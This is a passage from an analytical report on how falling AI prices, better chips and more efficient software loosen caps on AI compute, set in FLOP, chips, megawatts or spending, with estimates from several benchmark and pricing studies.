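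Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower. They priced whole benchmark runs instead of tokens, they left out the earliest years of the market, and they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Pricing whole runs matters most for reasoning models, which can have a low price per token but generate many tokens before they answer. Adamczewski's team excluded such models for this reason. Among the models they kept, the unit made less difference. In the largest gap they found, the cost of a benchmark run fell 200-fold per year while the price per token fell 400-fold. The number of models probably matters more. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis used only 36 distinct prices, so one unusually cheap model could change a trend considerably.

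Prices also fall faster for strong models than for weak ones. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA Diamond score and found that the price of the cheapest models in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest band. This is the reverse of the earlier example of a company that answers emails and does legal research, in which the routine task got cheaper faster. Tasks that weak models could already do in 2024 were cheap by then, so their prices had less room to fall. A regulator who measures the erosion rate on old, easy tasks would therefore underestimate how quickly a cap loosens for work that AI has only just learned to do.

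The sharpest disagreement comes from the difference between the cheapest model and the typical one. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, a period that covers most of the months in which Dichter found a 56-fold drop. Dichter followed the cheapest model that reached a certain level, and a single new release can move that price a long way. Zhu's index gives the cheapest model no special weight. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that Epoch AI's method does not measure average prices either.

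The cheapest model that can do a job is the better guide to what a compute cap permits, because a company that has run out of allowance has every reason to find it. The typical price is a better guide to what most customers will do. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model in their data, the annual fall in price shrank to 3.8-fold on GPQA Diamond and 1.6-fold on SWE-bench Verified. They think this is because many developers optimise for other things, such as speed.

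But the choice of model can't be the whole explanation. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above each of two fixed levels of capability, and it fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level. Some models had already passed both levels by January 2025, so the steepest fall was probably over. The price per token also doesn't reflect any saving from shorter answers. If a newer model needs a tenth of the tokens to reach the same score, the cost of a question falls tenfold even if the price per token stays the same.

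### From price to compute

Prices also reflect hardware costs and markups, neither of which affects a FLOP cap. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these from reductions in the number of operations by looking at open-weight models. Anyone with the hardware can host such a model, so competition keeps hosting companies from charging much more than the chips cost to run. Among the best-value open-weight models, the price of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold a year on AIME.

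The authors then removed the effect of cheaper chips, using an estimate that the cost of a given amount of hardware performance falls 30% a year. That is a factor of 1.43, and dividing by it leaves about 3.2 and 3.3. They call the remainder algorithmic progress. They attribute the difference between open-weight and proprietary models to competition, which squeezes the markups on proprietary models. Their figures imply this breakdown:

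| Benchmark | Total annual fall in price | Algorithmic progress | Cheaper hardware | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The last three columns multiply to give the total, apart from rounding. The price fell more than twice as fast on AIME as on GPQA Diamond, but the part due to software was almost the same. Most of the difference may come from what providers charged, so a regulator who looked only at prices could overestimate how much faster compute requirements fall for mathematics than for science questions.

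The central figure is close to the illustrative value of 3 in the earlier calculations, but it is very uncertain. On GPQA Diamond, the 90% interval for the software part runs from 1.5 to 6.8. Over four years, a fixed cap would permit about 100 times as much work at the central rate, 6 times as much at the low end and 2,000 times as much at the high end. To keep the permitted work constant over that period, a regulator who started with a cap of 50,000 H100s would have to lower it to between 9,000 and 24.

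The true fall in operations could be smaller than this, partly because the residual includes better use of chips. If a hosting company keeps its chips busier, its cost per token falls but the number of operations per token stays the same. The factor of 3 therefore fits a cap on the rated speed of installed chips better than a cap on operations performed.

Hosting companies' margins may also have shrunk as more companies entered the market, and chips may have become cheaper faster than 30% a year. If the cost of an operation halved each year, software would account for only a factor of 2.3 in the same fall in open-weight prices.

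The supporting evidence also implies a slower rate than Gundlach and colleagues suggest. They compare their result with that of Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2025), who found that energy efficiency rose 3.1-fold from 2023 to 2025 with the hardware held fixed. That is about 1.8-fold a year, and at that rate a fixed cap would permit ten times as much work after four years, rather than a hundred times.

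If hardware and competition contributed as much to Roodman's 13-fold figure as they did in the table, software would account for between 3.6- and 8-fold a year. This estimate mixes two sets of benchmarks and two periods, so it is only an indication that the 13-fold figure greatly overstates how fast a FLOP cap erodes.

### Price changes that involve no saving in compute

A model's list price can change while the model stays the same, which is the clearest sign that list prices follow business decisions. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and $20 from September 2022. OpenAI may have found cheaper ways to run it or accepted a lower margin.

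Such cuts are unusual, though. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case of a proprietary model changing price in their data. Zhu compared the lowest price of 203 models in July and August 2026 and found that 72% had not changed. From January 2025 to July 2026, the prices of models already on sale fell only about 7% a year.

Companies mostly compete by launching new models at low prices. Half of the total decline in Zhu's index took place in February and September 2025. The new models included o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight reasoning model, in February, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano in September. Models already on sale contributed almost nothing to the decline in either month. A launch price reflects both the developer's savings on compute and any margin it has given up to win customers.

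Gundlach and colleagues found that the lowest price in their middle band, models that score between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond, dropped suddenly, while open-weight models of the same quality showed no such drop. They suspect that competition caused it. Adamczewski's team considered shrinking margins as an explanation for their own results but found no clear evidence for them.

Some of the steep first phase of Roodman's curves probably reflects real savings in compute, not only companies giving up an early premium. Among open-weight models, whose hosts have little room to charge a premium, prices also fell faster for higher-scoring models than for lower-scoring ones. A cap could therefore loosen especially quickly for newly possible tasks, though by less than 75-fold a year.

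Prices could also be below costs. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's summary, objected that investors cover the losses of AI companies, and that adding those losses back would make the price curve much flatter. If the subsidies ended, prices would rise and companies would delegate less, but a cap in FLOP would permit as much work as before. To a regulator watching prices, the cap would seem to have tightened even though it had not changed.

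A model can have several list prices on the same day. Zhu found one with three at its release: the developer's discounted launch price, the standard price recorded by an aggregator, and the prices of resellers. Large customers also negotiate discounts that don't appear in public data. Gundlach and colleagues excluded models listed at zero, which they took to be promotional offers. They also ignored some price increases, which generally happened when cheap hosts stopped offering an old model.

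### What a benchmark price leaves out

Benchmark tasks are short and public and have known answers, so they are a poor stand-in for the work a company would delegate to AI. Developers may train models on the test questions, deliberately or by accident. A small, cheap model that has seen the questions can match an expensive model's score without matching its ability, which makes the price of that ability appear to fall faster than it does.

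Zhu checked for contamination by testing whether the benchmarks that anchor the capability scale behaved differently for models released in different years. Six of the nine testable benchmarks did, which is consistent with contamination, although models from different years also differ in other ways. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but in the version of the index most sensitive to them, it reduced the estimated annual fall in price per token from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold.

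Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish that it fell. Of three versions of that index, two rose and one fell, and every confidence interval included zero. Artificial Analysis had measured how many tokens each model used per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu applied that count to every earlier month. The index also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's data, too few to test Roodman's 13-fold fall. Zhu withdrew a per-task result from the paper's first version for these reasons. The tasks were benchmark tasks, with no people involved.

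Real work has further costs. A commenter under Roodman and Bye's summary, who posts as Mira, listed retries, the software around the model, checking, and the person who signs off before the output has any effect. Mira called the cost of all this the price of trust and expected it to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. The main parts fit in one formula:

cost per completed task = (cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ share of attempts that pass

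Erol and colleagues (2025) measured a similar cost, excluding checking. Their "cost-of-pass" is the expected cost of getting one correct answer, so for a model that fails half the time, it is twice the price per attempt. It fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and 3.2-fold a year on the 2024 AIME, which is harder.

Dichter's post describes how CatalystNeuro had a model read about ten thousand papers and decide whether each one reused a dataset from DANDI, a public archive of neuroscience data. This cost a little over $100 in August 2026. At March prices it would have cost several thousand dollars, and Dichter writes that the company could have afforded to do it only for a sample of the papers. The cost of a job falls much less when a person has to check the result.

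Suppose the March price was $4,000, and a person paid $40 an hour needed three minutes to check each answer. Checking all ten thousand answers would cost $20,000, so a 40-fold fall in the model's price would reduce the full cost of the job by only 16%, from $24,000 to about $20,100.

A cheaper model can even raise the total cost of a completed task. Suppose a task costs $1 per attempt and $2 to check, and 80% of attempts pass. Each completed task then costs $3.75. With a model that is a tenth of the price but passes only half the time, each completed task costs $4.20, because people spend more time checking failures. If compute falls in line with price, the compute per completed task still falls to about a sixth. A FLOP cap would therefore permit about six times as much of this work, but a company that checks every attempt would have no reason to switch.

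People's time therefore also limits delegation, and prices and FLOP don't measure it. Fifty reviewers who each check 20 results an hour get through 8,000 in an eight-hour day. The illustrative cluster in the last section could finish 1.3 million tasks in a day at 10^20 FLOP/s. As long as someone checks every result, the cap has no effect on this company, and the cap's erosion hardly matters.

But the falling price gives the company a reason to stop checking. In the DANDI example, checking would have made up 83% of the cost in March and over 99% in August. Spot checks on 5% of the papers would cut the August bill from $20,100 to $1,100. The company would then have fully delegated the other 95% of the decisions without using any more compute.

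## Hardware: more output from each dollar, watt and chip

Better and cheaper chips are part of the reason the price of AI is falling. These chips allow more computation under a cap on chips, megawatts or spending, but not under a cap on operations. They also let more people own a useful amount of computing power without a regulator noticing.

### Improvement on paper

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more computing performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It divided the combined rated performance of the chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. The result is slightly higher than the 43% implied by the hardware estimate that Gundlach and colleagues used. Using Epoch's figure instead would lower the software part of the price decline on GPQA Diamond only from 3.2-fold to 3.1-fold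 a year.

Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A regulator who lowered a spending cap every January by the average rate of improvement would have cut it too much in 2024 and too little in 2025.

A spending cap would also treat companies unequally. A dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about 2.5 times as much rated performance as one spent on Nvidia's GB300. That is partly because Epoch AI priced the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's large margin. Google could therefore do more under the same cap than a competitor that buys from Nvidia.

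Individual chips have improved more slowly. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that speed on 16-bit numbers rose 36% a year. An older report, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, gives a doubling time of about three years for energy efficiency. If these rates continued, fixed caps would loosen as follows, before any gains from software:

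| What improves | Annual growth | Cap that it loosens | Computation allowed after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | Spending on chips | 4.9 times |
| Speed per chip | 1.36-fold | Number of chips | 3.4 times |
| Speed per watt | About 1.26-fold | Megawatts | 2.5 times |

All three rates are based on chips' rated speeds, which poorly predict how much work a chip can do when it runs a language model.

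### How a chip writes one token

A model's parameters sit in memory beside the processor, and the chip has to move them to the processor to use them. *Memory-Bound Inference* works through an example with Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, running on one H100 for a single user:

1. Each parameter takes up two bytes in 16-bit format, so the whole model takes up 14 GB.
2. To write one token, the chip reads all 14 GB from memory. An H100 can read 3,350 GB a second, so this takes 4.2 milliseconds.
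3. The processor does one multiplication and one addition with each parameter, or 14 billion FLOP. At the H100's rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, this takes 14 microseconds.
4. The chip adds the new token to the text and reads all 14 GB again to write the next one.

The chip can generate at most 238 tokens a second this way, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

Reading a prompt is much more efficient than writing a reply because the chip can process all of the prompt's tokens together, loading the parameters once and using them for every token. The arithmetic for a 2,000-token prompt takes about 28 milliseconds, and the limit is now the speed of the processor rather than the memory. If the model then writes a 500-token reply, the writing accounts for a fifth of the total operations but about 99% of the total time.

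Providers narrow this gap by serving many users at once, so that each pass through the parameters produces a token for every user. But the chip also has to reread each conversation's cache, and an agent's cache can be very large. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, long agent sessions can fill the chip's fast memory, so operators have to move part of the cache to slower storage.

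Narahari (2026), in *GPU Compute vs Memory Bandwidth*, suggests dividing a chip's arithmetic speed by its memory speed to see which one limits a given job. The H100 can do 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, while generating a token needs only about one operation per byte read. The H200 has the same rated arithmetic speed but faster memory, which lowers its ratio to 206. An operator who replaced every H100 with an H200 could therefore generate up to 43% more text at the same rated FLOP/s.

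A chip can also do more work when a model's numbers are stored in fewer bits. As a rule, its operations per second double each time the number of bits is halved, according to Baseten, a company that hosts AI models. Smaller numbers are also quicker to move. In 4-bit format, the Llama model takes up 3.5 GB, which the H100 can read in about a millisecond. If developers reduce the precision too far, though, the answers get worse.

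### Finer units than FLOP

One way to account for number formats is to multiply a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. US export controls use the result, called Total Processing Performance, to decide which chips need a licence, and Epoch AI used it for its price figures. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 2×10^15 on 8-bit numbers, and both come to 1.6×10^16 bit-operations a second. A cap in this unit therefore applies equally to both formats.

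However, it would create a new way for the cap to erode. A company that converted its model from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers would use only a quarter as much of its allowance for each token. Under a cap that counted every operation equally, the conversion would not reduce the allowance used per token, but such a cap is harder to check.

Bit-operations also leave out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, described in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), includes both and expresses a chip's capacity as a number of GB300s. The links matter because a large model doesn't fit on one chip, and the chips that share it have to exchange results for every token. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), a post from a venture capital firm, gives SemiAnalysis's measurements of Nvidia's B200 chip running the model DeepSeek R1.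 Each chip produced 941 tokens a second in a standard eight-chip server and 4,130 in a rack that linked 72 chips. A cap on chips or on rated FLOP/s would not reflect this difference.

Using this index, Li measured 4.6-fold yearly growth in agent capacity, against 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit FLOP/s. If both rates continued for a second year, a regulator who watched only 8-bit FLOP/s would underestimate the two-year growth in agent capacity by a factor of three. Over the longer run, FLOP/s probably grew faster than agent capacity. According to Epoch AI's older report, rated speed per chip doubled every 2.3 years, but memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, took about 4.1 years to double. The recent reversal probably reflects newer systems designed for inference, which have more memory and more chips linked together. However, one year of data is a weak basis for setting a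 schedule.

Any such index depends on the work its designers have in mind. To estimate how much text the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce, Epoch AI had to pick a model (the open-weight Kimi K2.6) and several kinds of request. It assumed 8,000 tokens of input per 1,000 tokens of output for general use, and 25,000 or 128,000 for agents. Regulators defining a legal unit would have to make the same choices, and chipmakers would lobby over them. Some newer chips, such as Groq's, keep the model in memory on the processor itself, so a formula based on separate memory would measure them poorly. A regulator might therefore need a different conversion for each type of chip.

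### Agents per megawatt

A more direct approach is to measure how many AI agents a system can run at once. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, June 2026) introduced a benchmark that does this. The company recorded agents fixing problems in public software projects, in sessions of up to 200 turns, and replays those sessions on the hardware under test. It doubles the number of simultaneous agents until the system becomes too slow, then searches between the last two numbers for the exact limit.

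The minimum acceptable speed depends on the service level. For the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the least demanding level at launch required 20 tokens a second on three-quarters of requests and a first token within ten seconds on 95% of them. The most demanding required 180 tokens a second and a first token within three seconds. The company divides the maximum number of agents by the power the chips draw to get agents per megawatt.

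On this benchmark, Nvidia reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for its GB300 racks, about 24 times the 2,600 for the older H200. Per chip, the GB300 runs about 41 times as many agents (57.5 against 1.4), because it also draws about 1.7 times as much power. These gains are far larger than the long-run trends in rated speed and efficiency would suggest. The Senate's proposed data centre moratorium would apply to certain sites above 20 megawatts. If all the power went to the chips, a 20-megawatt site would run about 52,000 agents on H200s or 1.2 million on GB300s. Real sites would run fewer, because the benchmark excludes power for cooling, networking and ordinary processors.

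Part of the gap between the two chips comes from software. In the first results, Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and cautioned that the H200 might have more room to improve. Gains from software can be very large. According to Wing, AMD's MI355X chip served the Qwen3.5 model at 192 tokens a second in February 2026 and at 3,660 in May, after programmers made three changes to an open-source program for running models.

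The gap also depends on the model and the test. Nvidia claims that on AgentX, a similar benchmark from SemiAnalysis, the GB300 handles up to 15 times as much work per megawatt as the H200 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much with the larger Kimi K3. It claims that its next generation, Vera Rubin, will reach up to 30 times the GB300's figure when each user gets 160 tokens a second. Nvidia sells these chips, and "up to" refers to the most favourable case. Even so, a cap in megawatts could loosen more with one new generation of chips than the paper's trend in energy efficiency would allow in a decade.

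Gains per dollar are also larger on agent work than chip specifications suggest. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* found that Nvidia's B300, using 4-bit numbers, gave 12 times the H100's performance per dollar. SemiAnalysis describes the difference as four years of hardware plus a change of number format, which is about 1.9-fold a year. If chips had contributed that much to the price declines in the last section, software would account for only about a 2.5-fold annual fall, out of the 4.6-fold fall that Gundlach and colleagues found among open-weight models on GPQA Diamond. A cap on operations would then erode more slowly than their estimate suggests, while a cap on chips or spending would erode at about the estimated speed.

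Agents per megawatt is a closer measure of delegation than FLOP/s, but it counts only how many sessions the hardware can keep running. A system could score well even if its agents failed at their tasks. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* points out that testing whether agents complete their tasks correctly takes a different kind of evaluation.

The number of agents a system can run also depends on how fast each one has to be. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) compares results for a Vera Rubin system published in November 2026 by MLCommons, an industry group that runs standard benchmarks. With five requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each request. With 1,536 requests, it produced about 48,900 tokens a second, or 32 for each. Total output was 61 times higher, but each request ran at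 a fifth of the speed.

A company that has reached a cap on chips could therefore get more work done by slowing its agents down. This suits delegated work, because often nobody is waiting for the answer. A limit on how fast each copy of a model may run would push companies towards the settings that get the most total output from each chip, so it could increase the amount of work they delegate.

### Total capacity and small owners

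The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Emberson, in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total available capacity, rather than quarterly sales, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge.

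The 2.5-fold growth in sales combines a roughly 1.5-fold improvement in value for money with a 1.7-fold rise in spending. In Epoch AI's data, chip buyers spent about $39 billion in the last quarter of 2024 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in 2025 dollars.

By January 2026, the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That is enough for about 300 clusters at Aguirre's inference limit, counting in 8-bit operations. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough for 30 such clusters. An agreement among a few countries could cover most of this hardware. Stewart reports that 72% of global AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

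A fixed cap on total compute would become more restrictive as capacity grew. Suppose governments had frozen the world's usable compute at 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, companies would own about 39 million H100-equivalents by January 2027 and would have to leave more than 60% of them idle. Better software would still let companies do more work each year, but their stock of idle chips would grow, and so would the pressure to raise the cap or cheat.

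Better chips also make it cheaper to buy computing power that falls just below a regulatory threshold. Aguirre's remote-permission system starts at 10^18 FLOP/s. At the average performance per dollar of chips sold in late 2025, that much 8-bit computing power cost about $6 million, not counting servers and buildings. If performance per dollar keeps improving 49% a year, it will cost about $800,000 in 2030 and little more than $100,000 in 2035.

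At 2×10^18 FLOP per task and 30% of the rated speed, as assumed earlier, a cluster just below that threshold could finish about 13,000 long agent tasks a day without any software progress. A regulator could lower the threshold to catch such clusters, but would then have to deal with thousands of small firms, each with a few racks of chips.

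## Software: fewer operations for the same result

Better hardware makes each operation cheaper, while better software can reduce the number of operations a task needs. A cap on operations allows more work only when each token takes fewer operations or each task takes fewer tokens. Several of the best-known methods for running models instead keep chips calculating for more of the time. This allows more work under a cap on chips, megawatts or rated speed, but not under a cap on operations.

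### Running only part of the model

A traditional "dense" language model uses all its parameters to process each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion per token. At two FLOP per parameter, each token takes about 7.4×10^10 FLOP, about one-eighteenth as many as if the model used all its parameters.

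The true saving is smaller, because a dense model with 671 billion parameters would probably be more capable. The fair comparison is with the cheapest dense model that performs equally well. When Gundlach and colleagues compared open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, mixture-of-experts models offered the best value at medium and high cost. Dense models were the cheapest way to get a low score, but stopped improving at an error rate of about 40%. The researchers suspect that an expert must be a certain size to be useful, so dividing up a small model doesn't help. They don't credit the whole difference to the architecture, since the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may have had better data. Still, the mixture-of-experts design probably weakens a cap on operations more for hard tasks than for simple ones.

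### Reusing earlier computation

Without the cache described earlier, a model would have to recalculate its intermediate results for the whole conversation every time it wrote a token. For a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, that would mean processing about 1.1 million tokens. With a cache, the model processes about 2,500 tokens, or 450 times fewer. Practically every provider already uses one, so caching will not further increase what a model can do under a compute cap.

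Keeping the cache between requests is a more recent saving, and it matters most for agents. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to its history. The model processes 2.55 million tokens in total if the provider discards the cache after each step, but 100,000 if the provider keeps it, about 25 times fewer. Over 200 steps, the saving is about 100-fold. The model still does some arithmetic on the cached tokens, so the real saving in FLOP is somewhat lower.

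This saving allows more work under a cap on operations, and it makes compute per task depend heavily on how the provider stores its data. In the earlier example, an agent processes ten million tokens per task, and each token takes the full amount of arithmetic. If nine million came from a cache, the same cluster could finish up to ten times as many tasks.

### Keeping the chip busy

In the earlier example of Llama 2 7B on an H100, the chip took 4.2 milliseconds to read the model's parameters and only 14 microseconds to do the arithmetic for one user. If the chip processes a batch of users together, one read serves them all. With about 300 users, the arithmetic would take as long as the read, but the chip runs out of memory first. Each conversation of 2,500 tokens needs about 1.3 GB of cache, so an H100 with 80 GB of memory can hold the model and about 50 conversations.

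The chip also has to read those 50 caches each time it generates one token for each user. A full read takes 24 milliseconds, so the chip can generate about 2,100 tokens a second. That is nine times as many as for a single user, but only about 3% of the chip's rated speed. Batching can multiply a system's output, as the Vera Rubin results showed, but it doesn't change the number of operations per token.

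Lower-precision number formats don't change the number of operations either, but chips process numbers with fewer bits faster. A company under a cap on rated speed at 16-bit precision could therefore switch to 8-bit numbers and do about twice as much work. This gain can't continue for long, because 16 bits can be halved only four times before reaching a single bit.

Speculative decoding uses more operations but can take less time. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, which takes little longer than generating one token. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and replaces that token with its own. With the right rule for accepting tokens, the result is as good as if the large model had written everything.

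Suppose the small model drafts k tokens at a time and the large model accepts each with probability a. The average number of tokens gained per pass is then:

(1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

If a small model drafts four tokens at a time for a large model to check, and each has an 80% chance of being accepted, the pair produces an average of about 3.4 tokens per pass of the large model. If the small model is a twentieth of the size of the large one, text appears about 2.8 times as fast. But the large model processes five tokens on each pass to produce those 3.4, so the pair uses about 55% more operations per token than the large model alone. A company with a cap on operations would therefore have a reason to turn speculative decoding off, while one with a cap on chips might gain from it when few users are online.

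| Method | Effect on operations | Loosens a cap on operations? | Loosens a cap on chips or rated speed? | Loosens a cap on tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | Fewer per token | Yes | Yes | No |
| Smaller model of equal ability | Fewer per token | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeping the cache between requests | Fewer per reread token | Yes | Yes | Only if cached tokens don't count |
| Shorter reasoning, fewer steps | Fewer tokens per task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
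| Lower-precision numbers | None | No | Yes | No |
| Batching | None | No | Yes | No |
| Speculative decoding | More per token | No | Yes, with small batches | No |

### Reaching the same level with less training

Better training is behind the second row of the table. Researchers measure progress in training by how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same level of performance. The best-known estimate covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted this formula:

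loss = A ÷ N_eff^α + B ÷ D_eff^β

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N_eff, the effective number of parameters, is the real number N multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially over time. D_eff is the same for the number of training tokens, D. Pre-training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so improvements in the two multiply, and their doubling times combine as follows:

1 ÷ T_compute = 1 ÷ T_parameters + 1 ÷ T_data

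If parameters and data each became twice as effective every 16.8 months, for example, effective compute would double every 8.4 months, which is the paper's central estimate. This estimate means the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to threefold. In the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or a 64-fold to 1.5-fold fall each year.

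Other estimates are close to the central figure. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the 2024 result beside a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the threefold fall that Gundlach and colleagues inferred from prices. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the price-based figure is for running models and the 2024 result is for training them.

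Estimates based on benchmark scores are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale. To isolate the effect of training compute, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had built in the same way, but had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta. On average, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points. Better algorithms and data added about 0.297 points a year with compute held fixed. Since e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about 6, the training compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

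That result depends heavily on which model family is used. The LLaMA 2 models alone give a fourfold fall. The LLaMA 3.1 models give a 20-fold fall because extra compute helped them less, so the method attributes more of the progress to software.

### Catching up with an existing capability

The fastest well-known estimate comes from Aaron Scher, who asked in 2025 how quickly developers can match a capability that someone has already reached. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on Artificial Analysis's index. For every fifth point on the index, he listed the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) includes his estimate in its literature survey.

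On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, halving every 2.9 months. A weighted average, with weights that Scher chose by judgment, fell 57-fold a year, which he rounded to 60. After considering other research, he estimated a 20-fold fall a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

The individual lines vary even more widely, from a twofold to a 30,000-fold fall per year. The steepest begins with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an unusually large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band with roughly a tenth as much compute. Scher acknowledged that algorithms had not improved tenfold in a week.

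Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the 2025 paper on benchmarks, argued in the replies that such a wide spread showed the method was unreliable. Shah first suggested that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which had both used a lot of compute, accounted for the result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the average fell only to 44-fold, and Shah withdrew that objection.

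Shah still thought the method overestimated progress, because newer models are more likely to have seen the benchmark questions or similar material in training. They are also more likely to reason at length before they answer, which makes up for a smaller training run. But Shah agreed that threefold a year was too low for catching up, so the two ended up fairly close.

Scher and Shah each made a forecast for September 29, 2026. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after about 3.8×10^24 FLOP of training. They forecast the least training compute that any model would need to score 65 a year later:

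| Forecaster | Central forecast | 80% interval | Implied fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9×10^23 FLOP | 1.9×10^22 to 1.9×10^24 | 20-fold (2 to 200) |
| Shah | 3×10^23 FLOP | 6×10^22 to 10^24 | 13-fold (4 to 63) |

The date has passed, but no published check of either forecast is known. The index averaged ten benchmarks at the time of the forecasts and nine by August 2026, so a score of 65 no longer means the same thing. Checking the forecasts would require running the old benchmarks on small models released in 2026 and estimating how much compute their developers used.

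Shah's point about reasoning matters most for a cap on running AI, because such a cap has to count the compute a model uses to answer. Scher scored each model at its highest reasoning setting and left that compute out, on the grounds that inference usually costs little compared with the budget of someone who wants to misuse a model.

### Why the training estimates are so high

Anson Ho, the lead author of both the 2024 and 2025 papers, wrote the survey for Epoch AI. His best guess is that software now cuts the training compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Ho also finds this rate hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so it would make the newer model's training about a million times as efficient, and their designs don't look different enough to explain that.

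Better data could account for part of the gap. Developers once trained models on largely unfiltered web pages and now use filtered text, often with examples that another model wrote. Those examples can save a lot of compute in the final training run, but the count usually leaves out the compute the other model used to write them.

Another part may come from innovations that save more compute at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested older and newer designs in small training runs. These included the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, and the transformer, the design behind current language models. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3×10^16 FLOP. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the combined gain from the innovations exceeds 20,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale,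 88% of that gain comes from the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

If that is right, much of the measured progress comes from larger training runs that make better use of a few old ideas. With scale held at 10^18 FLOP, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency doubled about every 13 months (about 1.9-fold a year) rather than every eight. Almost all of that gain came from the one-time switch to transformers. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers another five orders of magnitude.

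Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect is small in the figures that AI companies use internally. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and their training runs don't grow much in that time. This reasoning wouldn't apply to estimates that compare models ten years apart, such as the 2024 one.

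The distinction between large and small models matters for a cap because companies give routine work to the cheapest model that can do it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the best models improved mostly through scale. Their training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, and the share of their performance explained by compute rose from 77% to 88%. By contrast, training compute fell quickly for the smallest models that reach a given score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, with shared algorithmic progress and each company's own methods making up for the reduction.

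### From training to inference

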